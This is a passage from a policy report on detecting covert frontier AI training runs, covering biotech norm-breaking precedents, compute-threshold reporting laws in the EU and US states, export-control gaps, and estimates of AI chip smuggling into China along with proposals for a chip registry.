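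David Evans of the University of Alberta needed less public support. With about $100,000 from Tonix, a drug company interested in a vaccine, his team reconstructed horsepox, a relative of smallpox that may be extinct in nature, from commercially made DNA. Critics objected that the experiment showed others that smallpox itself could be recreated. Evans reported the work to a World Health Organization committee in November 2016, and the public learned of it in July 2017. He had informed his university and Canadian agencies, but the committee suggested in its report that they might not have appreciated the work's significance. He broke no law and suffered no penalty.

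The U.S. government has since restricted both kinds of experiment, but only in research it funds. Its *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars federal money for work that could have serious consequences for society by making a biological agent more transmissible or reconstituting an extinct one. It replaces a 2024 policy and earlier frameworks from 2012, 2014 and 2017, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS to stop funding ‘dangerous’ life sciences research*. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, the virologist Wain-Hobson welcomes the policy and writes that it rules out experiments like those of Fouchier and Kawaoka. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, the American Society for Microbiology says the country should invest in safe facilities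 instead of prohibiting research that helps to detect and treat disease.

A privately funded repeat of the horsepox work would still be lawful under this policy. An American university that receives federal life sciences funds would have to report the work to its funding agency each year. A company laboratory with no federal money would only be strongly encouraged to set up similar oversight, and warned that failing to do so might affect its eligibility for funds later. The U.S. government says stopping all such research would require new legislation.

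Even for funded work, the policy relies mainly on what researchers declare. Applicants for federal money must state in writing whether their proposal falls within the prohibited or doubtful categories, and a central review body may audit up to 25 percent of the proposals declared to fall outside them. A false declaration therefore has at least a 75 percent chance of escaping the audit, though the funding agency may notice the problem when it reads the proposal. Penalties for failing to recognize and report prohibited work can include losing federal life sciences funding for up to five years, which would end many academic careers but would not affect a laboratory that never applied for that funding.

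### Two norms under test in 2026

In May 2025, three gene therapy organizations called for a ten-year international moratorium on using embryo editing in reproduction. Entrepreneurs began to seek private money for embryo editing the same year. Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* describes three startups that were considering pregnancies with edited embryos: Bootstrap Bio, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive. Aleksei Mikhalchenko, a biologist who had worked on embryo editing for six years, told Undark that he had seen no sign of anyone pushing it toward the clinic until several companies appeared at once.

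Preventive has raised about $30 million. Bibaleze.si's *Otroci po naročilu* names Sam Altman of OpenAI, his partner Oliver Mulherin, and Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, as backers, citing *The Independent* and *The Wall Street Journal*. It also says the company had considered early research in countries with looser rules, such as the United Arab Emirates. Lucas Harrington, Preventive's founder, says it currently has no plans to implant embryos and will publish its results, good or bad, before it considers trials. Manhattan Genomics closed in March 2026 after a dispute between its founders, and one of them, Cathy Tie, started Origin Genomics.

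Origin's work was still at an early stage in late September, when Tie showed reporters around its New York laboratory. NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026) reports that Origin's scientists take stem cells from donated embryos and test whether their gene editors can correct disease mutations in them. One couple who donated embryos also invested in the company. Tie was personally involved with He Jiankui after he left prison, but she says he has no part in Origin. She hopes to gather enough data to persuade Congress to lift its ban on the Food and Drug Administration considering any trial of edited embryos. Congress has renewed the ban in its annual spending laws since 2015.

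The United States still prohibits edited pregnancies, and no company has announced one. The firms say publicly that they want the law changed, which is a kind of compliance. This position also suits them for now, because they need investors and embryo donors and have little to gain from an illegal birth before the technique works reliably. They will be more tempted once it does. Origo's *Jön az à la carte-bébik kora* (2026) reports company claims that editing could cost as little as $5,000 if the law allowed it, a price at which an ordinary fertility clinic abroad could offer it. R. Alta Charo, a bioethicist, told NPR that she fears "genome-editing tourism". He Jiankui discussed such a business in August 2018, before the twins were born. It would have served wealthy foreign clients in China or Thailand.

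The call not to create mirror bacteria came much earlier in the technology's development. Many biological molecules have a left-handed and a right-handed form, and life uses almost entirely one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. In December 2024 a group of scientists warned in *Science* that such an organism might escape the viruses and predators that limit ordinary bacteria, and that human, animal and plant immune systems might fail to recognize it. According to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, a commentary by the co-hosts of a conference on the subject in Singapore, several members of the group had regarded making mirror organisms as a long-term goal until their own analysis changed their minds.

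Official bodies have since responded to the warning. The UN's scientific advisers called in March 2026 for a global forum on mirror life, UNESCO's bioethics committee wants a worldwide moratorium, and the July U.S. policy bars federal funding for research that creates mirror organisms. Yet no binding international ban exists, and many of the restrictions apply only to particular funders, according to The Straits Times. Scientists also disagree about which research to restrict, because mirror-image molecules make useful drugs but progress with them brings a whole mirror cell closer.

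The science writer Tom Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, reports that no group is known to be trying to make a mirror organism, although the European Union, the United States and China all funded projects working towards one, some as recently as 2019. This is encouraging, but the norm against making one has hardly been tested, because the experts Ireland cites think the technical problems would take another 10 to 30 years to overcome, and anyone who tried today would fail. A better sign is that people who had wanted to make such organisms gave up before they had committed careers and capital to the goal. AI companies can no longer do the same, because they have already spent hundreds of billions of dollars.

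### Publicity and the missing cases

The known cases differ in seriousness, but in nearly all of them the researcher wanted somebody to know about the result.

| Case | Standing of the experiment | How outsiders learned of it | Delay | What the researcher wanted known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rat insulin gene, 1977 | Broke a condition of NIH funding | Report in *Science* | About half a year | The result, but not the breach |
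| Cline, 1980 | Lacked required approval | Newspaper report | Three months | Probably a success, if he had one |
| H5N1, 2011 | Approved and publicly funded | The researcher announced it | None after the announcement | Everything |
| Horsepox, 2016 | Lawful and privately funded | The researcher told an international committee | Eight months from the committee to the public | Everything |
| He Jiankui, 2018 | Broke Chinese rules and an international norm | Trial registry, then a journalist | 17 months from first recruitment; about six weeks from the births | The births, at a time of his choosing |

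Ambition made these scientists much easier to detect. A scientist who breaks a norm to be first has to announce the result to get credit, and an academic who wants to publish has to show methods and data. Both leave evidence that journalists and colleagues can follow up without any power to search. But this evidence often appears late. He Jiankui's registry entry appeared after the twins had been born, and Cline's patients had already been treated when the newspaper found out.

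No violator in the table wanted permanent secrecy for the whole project, and this may be because such violators are rare or because nobody has found them. The list contains only cases that came to light, so it cannot settle the matter. Suppose outsiders discover a share q of the breaches that researchers try to conceal. Then for every k such breaches on record, the expected number still hidden is about

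k × (1 − q) / q.

The insulin and Cline cases are the two in the table where the researcher had no evident plan to reveal the breach itself. If outsiders discover half of such breaches, we would expect about two more that nobody knows of. If they discover one in ten, we would expect 18 more. Estimating q, the fraction discovered, would require a source independent of these cases, such as random audits or an anonymous survey of researchers.

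The delays in the table are biased in the same way. Quick discoveries are overrepresented because a breach that stays hidden for thirty years can't appear in a record compiled after ten. These cases therefore don't show that outsiders usually learn of a violation within a year and a half. Secret state weapons programs, whose managers wanted no scientific credit, have stayed hidden for much longer.

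Frontier AI resembles these fields in that few teams can do the work and many of their members know one another. Outsiders such as former colleagues, advisers and investors would probably know about a covert training run too, but He Jiankui's case suggests that they may not report it. The scientists who heard of his plans were eminent, lived in another country and had little to fear from him, and at least two of them told him they disapproved. An engineer has more to lose by reporting his own employer, so a verifier should expect him to be less likely to come forward.

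Large AI training runs are easier to verify than the work in these biology cases because they need far more equipment. Evans reconstructed the horsepox virus for about $100,000, and He Jiankui needed a small laboratory and the help of fertility doctors. The chips for a 10^26 FLOP run cost $1 billion, ten thousand times the horsepox budget. None of the biologists had to make a purchase that would have looked unusual. Rules that restrict suppliers and owners of equipment therefore give regulators much more leverage in AI than they did in gene editing, at least while large runs still need that much hardware.

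The commercial value of AI models makes covert training harder to detect. A scientist gains no reputation from a gene-edited child unless he can show that the edit took place, whereas a company can profit from a model without telling anyone how or when it trained it. AI developers also have no equivalent of the journal editor who insists on a registry entry. The closest match is the insulin team, which had a valuable result and commercial rivals, and published the result without mentioning the breach. A developer that sells a covertly trained model would likewise have to explain its unexpectedly capable product, but could give a false account of the training. A developer that used the model only for its own research or trading would not have to explain anything.

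## Laws that require training runs to be reported

Most reporting laws use training compute to define which models they cover, but they don't require a developer to report until it releases the model or the model causes serious harm. Only the European Union's AI Act and an American order that has since been revoked make the training run itself reportable.

### What each law requires

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the government demand information from industry. Companies had to report current or planned training of any model above 10^26 operations, how they protected the model from theft, and the results of safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report each cluster's location and computing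 power. In September 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, proposed requiring quarterly reports covering activities planned for the next six months. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, before BIS finalized the rule.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or of learning that it will. Training on this scale takes planning, so a provider usually knows before training starts that it will reach the threshold. The provider must then test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep a record of the training compute. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties by demanding documents, examining models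 and imposing fines. But the act covers models that a provider places on the EU market, and largely exempts research and development before that point.

Three American states have adopted almost the same definition. California's *SB 53* (2025) covers foundation models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It calls a developer "large" if it and its affiliates had combined revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

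| Law | Compute threshold | What the developer must report, and when | Recipient | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, revoked January 2025 | 10^26 FLOP, or a cluster capable of 10^20 FLOP/s | Current and planned training; quarterly under the draft rule | Commerce Department | $10,000 and a year in prison |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Notice within two weeks | European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
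| California SB 53, since January 2026 | 10^26 FLOP | Model report on release; internal-use risk summaries, normally quarterly; incidents within 15 days | The public; Office of Emergency Services | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 10^26 FLOP | Registration; model report on release; quarterly internal-use summaries; incidents within 72 hours | The public; a new office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation; $1,000 a day for registration failures |
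| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | 10^26 FLOP | Regular internal-use summaries; incidents within 72 hours; yearly independent audits from 2028 | Emergency management agency; attorney general for incidents | Civil penalties, with a separate limit for repeat violations |

Only large developers have to register in New York, undergo audits in Illinois, or send internal-use summaries to any of the three states. A smaller company that trains a frontier model must still publish a basic report when it releases the model in California or New York, but the main penalty clauses in both states apply only to large developers. Personal wealth is not revenue, so a billionaire-funded project with no sales could spend $1 billion on chips and still count as small, unless it was affiliated with a company that had large sales.

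New York comes closest to licensing AI development. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model even partly in the state without filing a disclosure statement that lists its names, offices, main owners and contacts. These statements will give New York a register of developers, but they need not list data centers or training runs.

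Illinois adds audits by outside parties. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes them as a move away from relying on developers' own documents. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the developer hires the auditor, so the audit is more like a company's financial audit than a government inspection.

California's lawmakers considered tougher terms before they passed SB 53. An analysis published by the California Legislature lists amendments that cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and made companies' assessments of internal use confidential.

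### Whether the state laws will last

Congress could still override the state laws, though it had passed no comprehensive AI law by the start of December 2026. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. A White House framework and a proposed Federal Trade Commission statement followed in 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that none of these is a statute.

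The White House has had more success stopping a bill before it passed. Utah's HB 286 would have required developers whose training runs exceed 10^26 operations to report safety incidents to the state. In February 2026 the administration called the bill "unfixable", and it died in the state senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

The leading federal proposal, the FRONTIER Act, also uses a threshold of 10^26 operations. As introduced in July, it would have barred states from imposing new risk transparency, audit and incident reporting requirements on developers. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that one of the bill's sponsors, Representative Lori Trahan, released an outline on November 19 that would let states keep laws that are more protective than the federal one. Her party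 takes control of the House in January. Technology companies still want a single standard, but the state laws look less likely to be overridden than they did in the summer.

### A developer that says nothing

A hypothetical American company has $2 billion in annual revenue and researchers in San Francisco and New York. On January 1, 2027, it starts a training run on 29,000 H100s in a rented Texas data center and tells no authority. At 40 percent utilization, the chips perform about 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP) a day, so the run passes 10^25 FLOP on January 10 and 10^26 on April 10. It ends on April 30 at 1.2×10^26. The company then uses the model only for its own research.

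New York has the earliest chance to notice a hidden run. The state's new office, DIGIT, has told large developers to register by January 1, and its staff can compare the register with what they read about the industry. If the company has never registered, staff might write to it after reading a news story about its hiring. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that a state spokesperson declined to explain how the state would enforce the law against unregistered companies. If the company registered because of an earlier model, the hidden run would not necessarily change its filing.

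The internal-use summaries are the next opportunity. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) says that under current guidance they are due within 30 days of the end of each quarter, so the summary for January to March is due by April 30, the day training ends. The company leaves the new model out of this summary and a similar one it sends to California's Office of Emergency Services. Neither state's office has an independent list of training runs to check against, so both would probably learn of the omission only from an employee. Members of the public may report critical safety incidents to either state, but that category does not include a training run that harms nobody.

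Illinois' audit requirement, if it covers the company, begins eight months after the run ends. An auditor who asked for the cloud bills would find about 84 million chip-hours that could not be attributed to any published model. But the auditor might check only whether the company had followed its own safety framework, and so never ask for the bills.

The company does not have to notify the Commission while it keeps the model to itself and out of the EU market. If it had planned a European release from the start, its notice would have been due no later than January 24, two weeks after the run passed 10^25 operations, and probably before training began. If it skipped the notice and released the model in September, the Commission could become suspicious because the model performed too well for its declared size, or because the Commission's panel of independent scientists raised an alert. The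 Commission could then demand the training records, about eight months after the deadline.

Under the revoked order and its draft rule, the company would have had to report its plan in 2026. This too would have been a self-report, and the order's only cross-check was a separate duty to report clusters, starting at 10^20 FLOP/s, or about 100,000 H100s. The Texas cluster is less than a third of that size, so that duty would not have applied to it.

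The data center's owner knows that one customer has used 29,000 chips for four months, but none of the laws in the table that are in force requires the owner to tell anyone.

### Know-your-customer rules and rented servers abroad

Know-your-customer rules are meant to close this gap by placing a duty on the supplier, as banking law has long done to prevent money laundering. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed such a rule for American cloud companies. They would have had to verify who their foreign customers were, including the real owners behind a company, and make foreign resellers do the same. They would also have had to report any foreign customer who trained a large model that could assist malicious cyber activity. The rule would still not have covered the Texas run, because the customer was American.

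The department had not finalized the proposal when Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which had called for the part about AI training. No general duty to report training runs appears to have replaced it.

In June 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with suitcases of hard drives holding training data. Their employer had rented about 300 servers there with advanced Nvidia chips, which American rules barred it from buying. OECD's *Chinese AI Firms Evade US Chip Ban by Training Models Abroad*, an automated digest of the press coverage, also lists a story that a Malaysian ministry was looking into a possible breach. At the usual eight chips per server, 300 servers hold 2,400 chips. If they were H100s, they could perform about 8×10^24 operations in 100 days, which is below every threshold for general-purpose models in the table.

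The engineers were probably not breaking American law as most companies then understood it. Since October 2023, export rules had barred the sale of advanced chips to third countries "for an entity" with its headquarters in China, but they did not expressly mention renting out the chips' computing power. BIS had advised that providing computing capacity was a service outside its rules, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). BIS now maintains that the 2023 rule prohibited such rentals all along. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) mocks this claim, and BIS weakened the claim by supporting a bill in Congress that would give it authority over remote access. A company fighting a penalty for an old rental will certainly cite both the earlier advice and BIS's support for the bill.

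BIS explicitly restricted such rentals on November 19, 2026. Anyone who exports or transfers advanced American chips now needs a license if they know that a data center will use them to provide significant computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a U.S. arms embargo, or to subsidiaries of those companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed that BIS uses, and applies across data centers linked to work as one. A data center already serving such customers has until February 17, 2027 to obtain a license.

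This limit is much lower than those in the reporting laws. TechCrunch calculated that it is equivalent to about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). A cluster of that size would need more than ten years to reach 10^26 FLOP. The Malaysian rental would have been about three times the limit.

The rule also requires people other than the developer to ask about a data center's customers. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that BIS expects exporters to keep records of how a foreign data center checks its customers and who ultimately owns those customers. If the data center cannot or will not answer, the exporter must resolve the doubt before shipping. An exporter that follows the rule would therefore ask about a Chinese-owned customer before the chips arrived and training began.

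These checks focus on who the customer is and provide little information about how it uses the chips. They exempt recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers, so a data center may have to take a customer's word about its workload. They do not cover American, European or Emirati customers that train in secret, and a customer from a restricted country may conceal its ownership. An identity check alone would also not reveal that one job had been split among several cloud companies. Authorities in the host country could supply some of the missing information. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centers there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use.

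### Criticisms of reporting laws

Self-reporting laws restrain honest developers far more than dishonest ones. They make silence an offense, but the state penalties are too small to deter anyone with a serious project. A $1 million penalty is 0.1 percent of the cost of the chips for a 10^26 FLOP run, and New York's daily penalty for failing to register adds up to $365,000 a year. The EU could fine the imaginary company $60 million, which is substantial but only about 6 percent of the hardware's purchase price.

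Self-reporting can help verifiers find covert training runs because honest reports narrow the search. If most developers report their large runs and the sites they use, a verifier can concentrate on the clusters that no report accounts for. Current laws provide only part of this benefit because they do not require developers to say where they train. A legal duty to report also allows prosecutors to charge developers who fail to do so.

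A second criticism is that training compute is a poor measure of risk. In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Sara Hooker argued that the relation between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. A small model trained on well-chosen data can outperform a larger one, and a company can make a finished model more capable by letting it compute for longer on each answer. Earlier that year, Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler had defended compute as a first filter for models that deserve a closer look, because developers can estimate it before training and it is cheap to measure. The EU AI Act takes roughly this approach. A provider can argue that its model is harmless despite exceeding 10^25 FLOP, and the Commission can designate a smaller model on other grounds.

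Compute is also useful for detecting covert runs because it requires chips and electricity, which outsiders can sometimes observe, whereas they cannot judge a secret model's abilities. The case for a compute threshold is therefore stronger for finding hidden training than for ranking known models by danger.

Fixed thresholds also become outdated. As runs above 10^26 FLOP become common, the reports will cover more developers who are far from the frontier. Meanwhile, better algorithms let developers reach the same abilities with less compute. If the compute needed for a given level of ability falls threefold a year, matching a model that took 10^26 FLOP to train would take about 1.1×10^25 FLOP two years later. The state laws would not cover the later model, and the EU's presumption would only just cover it.

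The Commission can amend its threshold without new legislation, and California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by January 1, 2027, whether to update the state's definitions. SB 53 requires the department to consider whether developers can know before training that they are covered, and whether outsiders can verify it. Raising the threshold would spare ordinary developers but leave more of the capable models unreported.

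Companies' main complaint is that reports expose trade secrets. California and New York let developers redact what they publish, and exempt incident reports and internal-use assessments from public records requests. Fist and colleagues say that most leading companies in the United States and China probably already know the industry's general technical trends, though they accept that specific breakthroughs may need to stay secret. Confidential filing protects secrets better from rival companies than from foreign intelligence agencies. A government file listing the location and purpose of every large run would be an obvious target for those agencies, and a verifier would have to protect it from them.

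### Proposals for wider disclosure

Several American proposals from 2026 would extend reporting to models that companies never release. The FRONTIER Act would require confidential reports to the Commerce Department on risks from internal use. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June, would cover an internal model that had shown, unprompted, that it could materially speed up or automate AI research. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that Trahan's revision of the FRONTIER Act adds disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement.

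The hypothetical company keeps its model in-house and uses it for research, so these proposals would give it fewer grounds for not reporting. But automated research, like other AI research, may need only a handful of chips, and an outsider who sees a busy cluster cannot tell whether people or AI systems designed the experiments. A verifier would therefore depend on the company's own account even more than under current laws.

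Fist and colleagues would require disclosure only of risk management, incidents, whistleblower protection and the principles that models are trained to follow. Plan A, an agreement between the United States and China proposed by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, goes much further. It would make public almost anything an AI researcher at a participating company could see, including training code and experimental results, but would keep model weights and customer data protected.

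Planned Obsolescence, a blog whose author works at METR, supports open research after a frustrating experience with a questionnaire. METR had asked companies about the risk of losing control of their models. It had to justify each question in advance, could not ask for a detailed account of the training process, and received answers that lawyers and communications staff had reviewed. A friend of the author compared this to auditing a building's security by asking the owner whether any doors might be unlocked. With open research, outsiders could inspect the work themselves, and a company that wanted to hide a run would have to keep its code and results out of a system its own researchers used every day.

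The author concedes that openness on this scale would wipe out very valuable intellectual property and lose the United States much of its lead over China, and expects a more limited system based on outside audits. Openness would also help anyone training in secret outside the agreement, who could copy the latest methods without publishing anything in return. Those methods would let a hidden project use fewer chips and less power, which would make it harder to find.

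## Counting and tracking AI chips

A secret project can copy published methods for free, but it has to buy its chips from someone. The few companies that make advanced chips know fairly precisely how many they have produced, but they increasingly lose track of the chips as they pass through server makers, resellers and front companies. The best evidence of how many go untracked comes from China. The United States has tried since October 2022 to keep its best AI chips out of the country, and prosecutors, journalists and researchers have looked for the ones that got in.

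### From the factory to the data center

A chip designer such as Nvidia sends its design to a manufacturer, usually TSMC in Taiwan, which prints many copies of it on a silicon disk called a wafer. A standard wafer fits roughly 60 chips the size of an H100, so the 29,000 chips for a 10^26 FLOP run would come from about 500 wafers, plus extra to allow for defects. The manufacturer or a specialist firm cuts up the wafers, tests the chips and packages the good ones with stacks of fast memory. Server makers such as Dell and Super Micro then build the packaged chips into complete machines. The largest cloud companies buy in bulk, while smaller customers go through distributors and resellers.

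| Stage | Who keeps records | What the records show | How chips go missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia and its rivals | Orders placed with the manufacturer | A front company orders for a hidden buyer |
| Fabrication | TSMC | Wafers finished, share of chips that fail | Staff record good chips as scrap |
| Packaging | TSMC and specialist firms | Chips and memory stacks used | As above, but the memory count must also match |
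| Server assembly | Server makers | Serial numbers, first buyer | The first buyer is a front |
| Distribution | Distributors, shippers, customs | Invoices and declarations | Resale that nobody reports, false labels |
| Data center | The owner | Inventory, repairs | The owner moves chips after delivery |

Fabrication is the easiest stage to audit because so few factories do it, but an accurate count there does not guarantee that the customer is honest. In 2024 TSMC told the U.S. government that it might have made chips that ended up with Huawei, a Chinese company barred from buying them. According to *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, the U.S. government was investigating TSMC's role.

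Most known losses happen after the server maker's sale. *AI chip smuggling into China* (Grunewald and Aird, 2023) describes two routes that could carry large numbers of chips. In the first, shell companies in several countries place small orders with distributors. In the second, smugglers set up a real cloud company, buy in bulk from Nvidia or a server maker, keep some of the chips for paying customers and ship the rest to China. The second route is harder to detect because a visiting inspector will find a working data center. An export enforcement expert told Grunewald and Aird that such a front could go unnoticed for years.

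### How many chips reached China

The CNAS report estimates that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. It simulated the two smuggling routes, drawing the number of front companies and the size of their orders at random from ranges based on known cases. CNAS also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips, which implied a total stock of around 100,000 H100s. CNAS calls the listings patchy and probably unreliable, and sellers can easily advertise chips they do not have.

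Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) covers a longer period and measures computing power instead of counting chips. It estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That median estimate would be about a third of all the AI compute in China. It combines two calculations of the total.

The first calculation starts from chips that prosecutors or journalists say went missing, which add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI then discounts this for false or exaggerated allegations and for chips that never arrived, and scales it up for cases nobody has discovered:

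smuggled total ≈ alleged total × share that really reached China ÷ share of smuggling detected.

If half of the alleged chips reached China, and the authorities and the press detect a quarter of all smuggling (Epoch AI's median assumption), then about 560,000 chips were smuggled in total. At 10 percent detection the total rises to 1.4 million, and at 80 percent it falls to 176,000. Epoch AI's full model gives a similar range, from 180,000 to 1.6 million. The detection rate affects the result more than any other input, and Epoch AI based it partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud because it had no closer evidence.

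The second calculation starts with sales in China. It multiplies the number of dealers in smuggled chips, between 38 and 150 in 2024, by the number of chips each sells in a year, then adds an allowance for buyers who bypass the dealers. This gives a median of 700,000. The two results are not fully independent, because both calculations use some of the same cases.

The cases of Super Micro and Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, account for nearly nine tenths of the alleged total. If both had stayed hidden, the public evidence would have covered only about 30,000 H100-equivalents, and any estimate based on it would have been far too low. Early forecasts were also too low. In 2023, Grunewald and Aird thought a determined effort could smuggle about 5,500 chips into China in 2025, and they were 95 percent confident the number would be no more than 200,000. Epoch AI's median estimate for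 that year is 280,000 chips.

Customs statistics provide a separate check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. A sixfold gap in the product that smugglers want most is hard to explain by differences in record-keeping, such as how each country treats goods in transit, though these often cause trade figures to disagree.

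Purchase contracts show where some restricted chips end up. *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips*, by C4ADS, an American nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, examined Chinese contracts from July 2025 to mid-January 2026. Universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips for about $1.7 million, often as one item in a large order for many products. The sellers were frequently regional dealers with no established license to sell Nvidia's products. The contracts establish that state institutions buy restricted chips openly enough for outside researchers to find records of the purchases. However, a count of 56 chips is almost no help in estimating the scale of the trade, and some of the chips may not have been smuggled. One contract was for four A100s, a model that Chinese companies could import legally until October 2022.

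### What the prosecutions show

The largest case concerns about $2.5 billion of servers, widely believed to be Super Micro's, which a company in Southeast Asia ordered in 2024 and 2025. In March 2026, U.S. prosecutors charged three men with conspiring to send such servers on to China. The Vanguard USA's *Broker pleads guilty in $2.5B Nvidia server diversion case* reports the prosecutors' claim that at least $510 million of them went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. If that shipment had the same mix of chips that Epoch AI assumes for the whole scheme, it contained the equivalent of about 29,000 H100s. In roughly three weeks, the smugglers would have moved enough hardware for a 10^26 FLOP training run, about ten months before the charges became public.

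The case also shows how a physical inspection can fail. The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* reports that one of the three defendants, the broker Ting-Wei Sun, was accused of helping to stage dummy servers for a Commerce Department inspector in December 2025, when the real ones had already gone to China. Prosecutors say there were thousands of dummies and that the men had moved labels and serial number stickers onto them. Sun pleaded guilty on October 8, 2026. Constantin's (2026) *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* reports that the second defendant, Super Micro co-founder Wally Liaw, denies the charges. The third is a fugitive, and the company is not a defendant.

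Checking the buyer's electricity supply might have raised suspicion much earlier. Epoch AI estimates that the scheme involved about 80,000 chips, which would need more than 100 MW even if each used only 1.3 kW, as an H100 does. Prosecutors say the buyer could neither store nor use the quantities it ordered.

The other cases are much smaller. The chip counts below are Epoch AI's.

| Case | Chips | Legal action |
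|---|---|---|
| Super Micro servers | about 80,000 | Three charged in March 2026, one guilty plea |
| Two Singapore schemes | about 15,600 | Three men charged with fraud in early 2025 |
| Hao Global, Texas | 1,776 | Guilty plea |
| ALX Solutions, California | about 1,600 | Two people charged in August 2025 |
| Janford Realtor, Florida | 400 | Indictment in November 2025 |

The Megaspeed allegations, which involve some 50,000 chips, rest on reporting by Bloomberg and have led to a U.S. investigation but no charges.

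Reuters reported in August 2025 that U.S. authorities had secretly put location trackers in selected shipments of AI servers, either in the packaging or inside the machines. Trackers can reveal a shipment's whole route, including middlemen who aren't named on any invoice. But investigators have to suspect a shipment before it leaves in order to plant one, and suspected smugglers have warned each other to look for the devices, according to a court filing.

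Large orders can also prompt the manufacturer to check. One broker's sale of 2,400 chips for $120 million was big enough to require a visit from Nvidia staff to check that the equipment was properly installed. Epoch AI still counts all 2,400 chips as diverted. The government has few inspectors of its own. According to CNAS, BIS had about $55 million for enforcement, while smugglers probably made $140 million from three reported deals.

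Supplying chips for a covert training run under a future agreement would be harder in one respect than supplying the Chinese market. Selling restricted chips is legal inside China, so smugglers only need to hide them until they cross the border. Buyers can then install them in ordinary data centers, advertise them and have them repaired. Under an agreement that bound every country, the operator of a covert run would have to hide the chips for as long as it used them. A government hiding its own run could still give the operator protection similar to what buyers have in China.

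### How a registry would work

A chip registry would give a verifier one list of who holds each chip and where. Grunewald and Aird proposed that BIS keep one for controlled chips outside the United States, and CNAS suggests using BIS's existing powers to require notice of every export, re-export and change of ownership. Neither proposal would count chips inside the United States, so a registry meant to catch covert training anywhere would have to include those too.

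Registration of new chips could begin at the final factory test. The manufacturer would enter each working chip's serial number and, if the chip has a built-in secret digital key, the matching public key. Seller and buyer would both report each sale, so a false entry by one would conflict with the other's. The final buyer would report the address where it installed the chip and any later move. An owner who scrapped a chip would have to return it or show an inspector the remains, because otherwise owners could easily claim that missing chips had broken.

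Chips already sold are the bigger problem. A verifier could begin with the sales records of Nvidia and the server makers, require current owners to declare what they hold, and compare the two. Repair requests and software downloads could help locate some of the undeclared chips. An amnesty might persuade owners who bought from doubtful resellers to come forward. But some chips would remain untraced, and they would matter for years. If the world's stock of AI compute doubled annually, the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents that customers held in late 2025 would be an eighth of the total three years later, but they could still supply more than 500 runs of 29,000 chips each.

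To find what is missing, an auditor would reconcile production with holdings, much as nuclear inspectors balance a plant's uranium:

unaccounted for = chips made − chips in stock or transit − chips verified at declared sites − chips verified as destroyed.

Such a comparison revealed a discrepancy at Megaspeed. Bloomberg found that the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia counted the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, leaving about 50,000 unaccounted for. These might have been in storage or at a customer's site, so Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that Megaspeed smuggled none of them.

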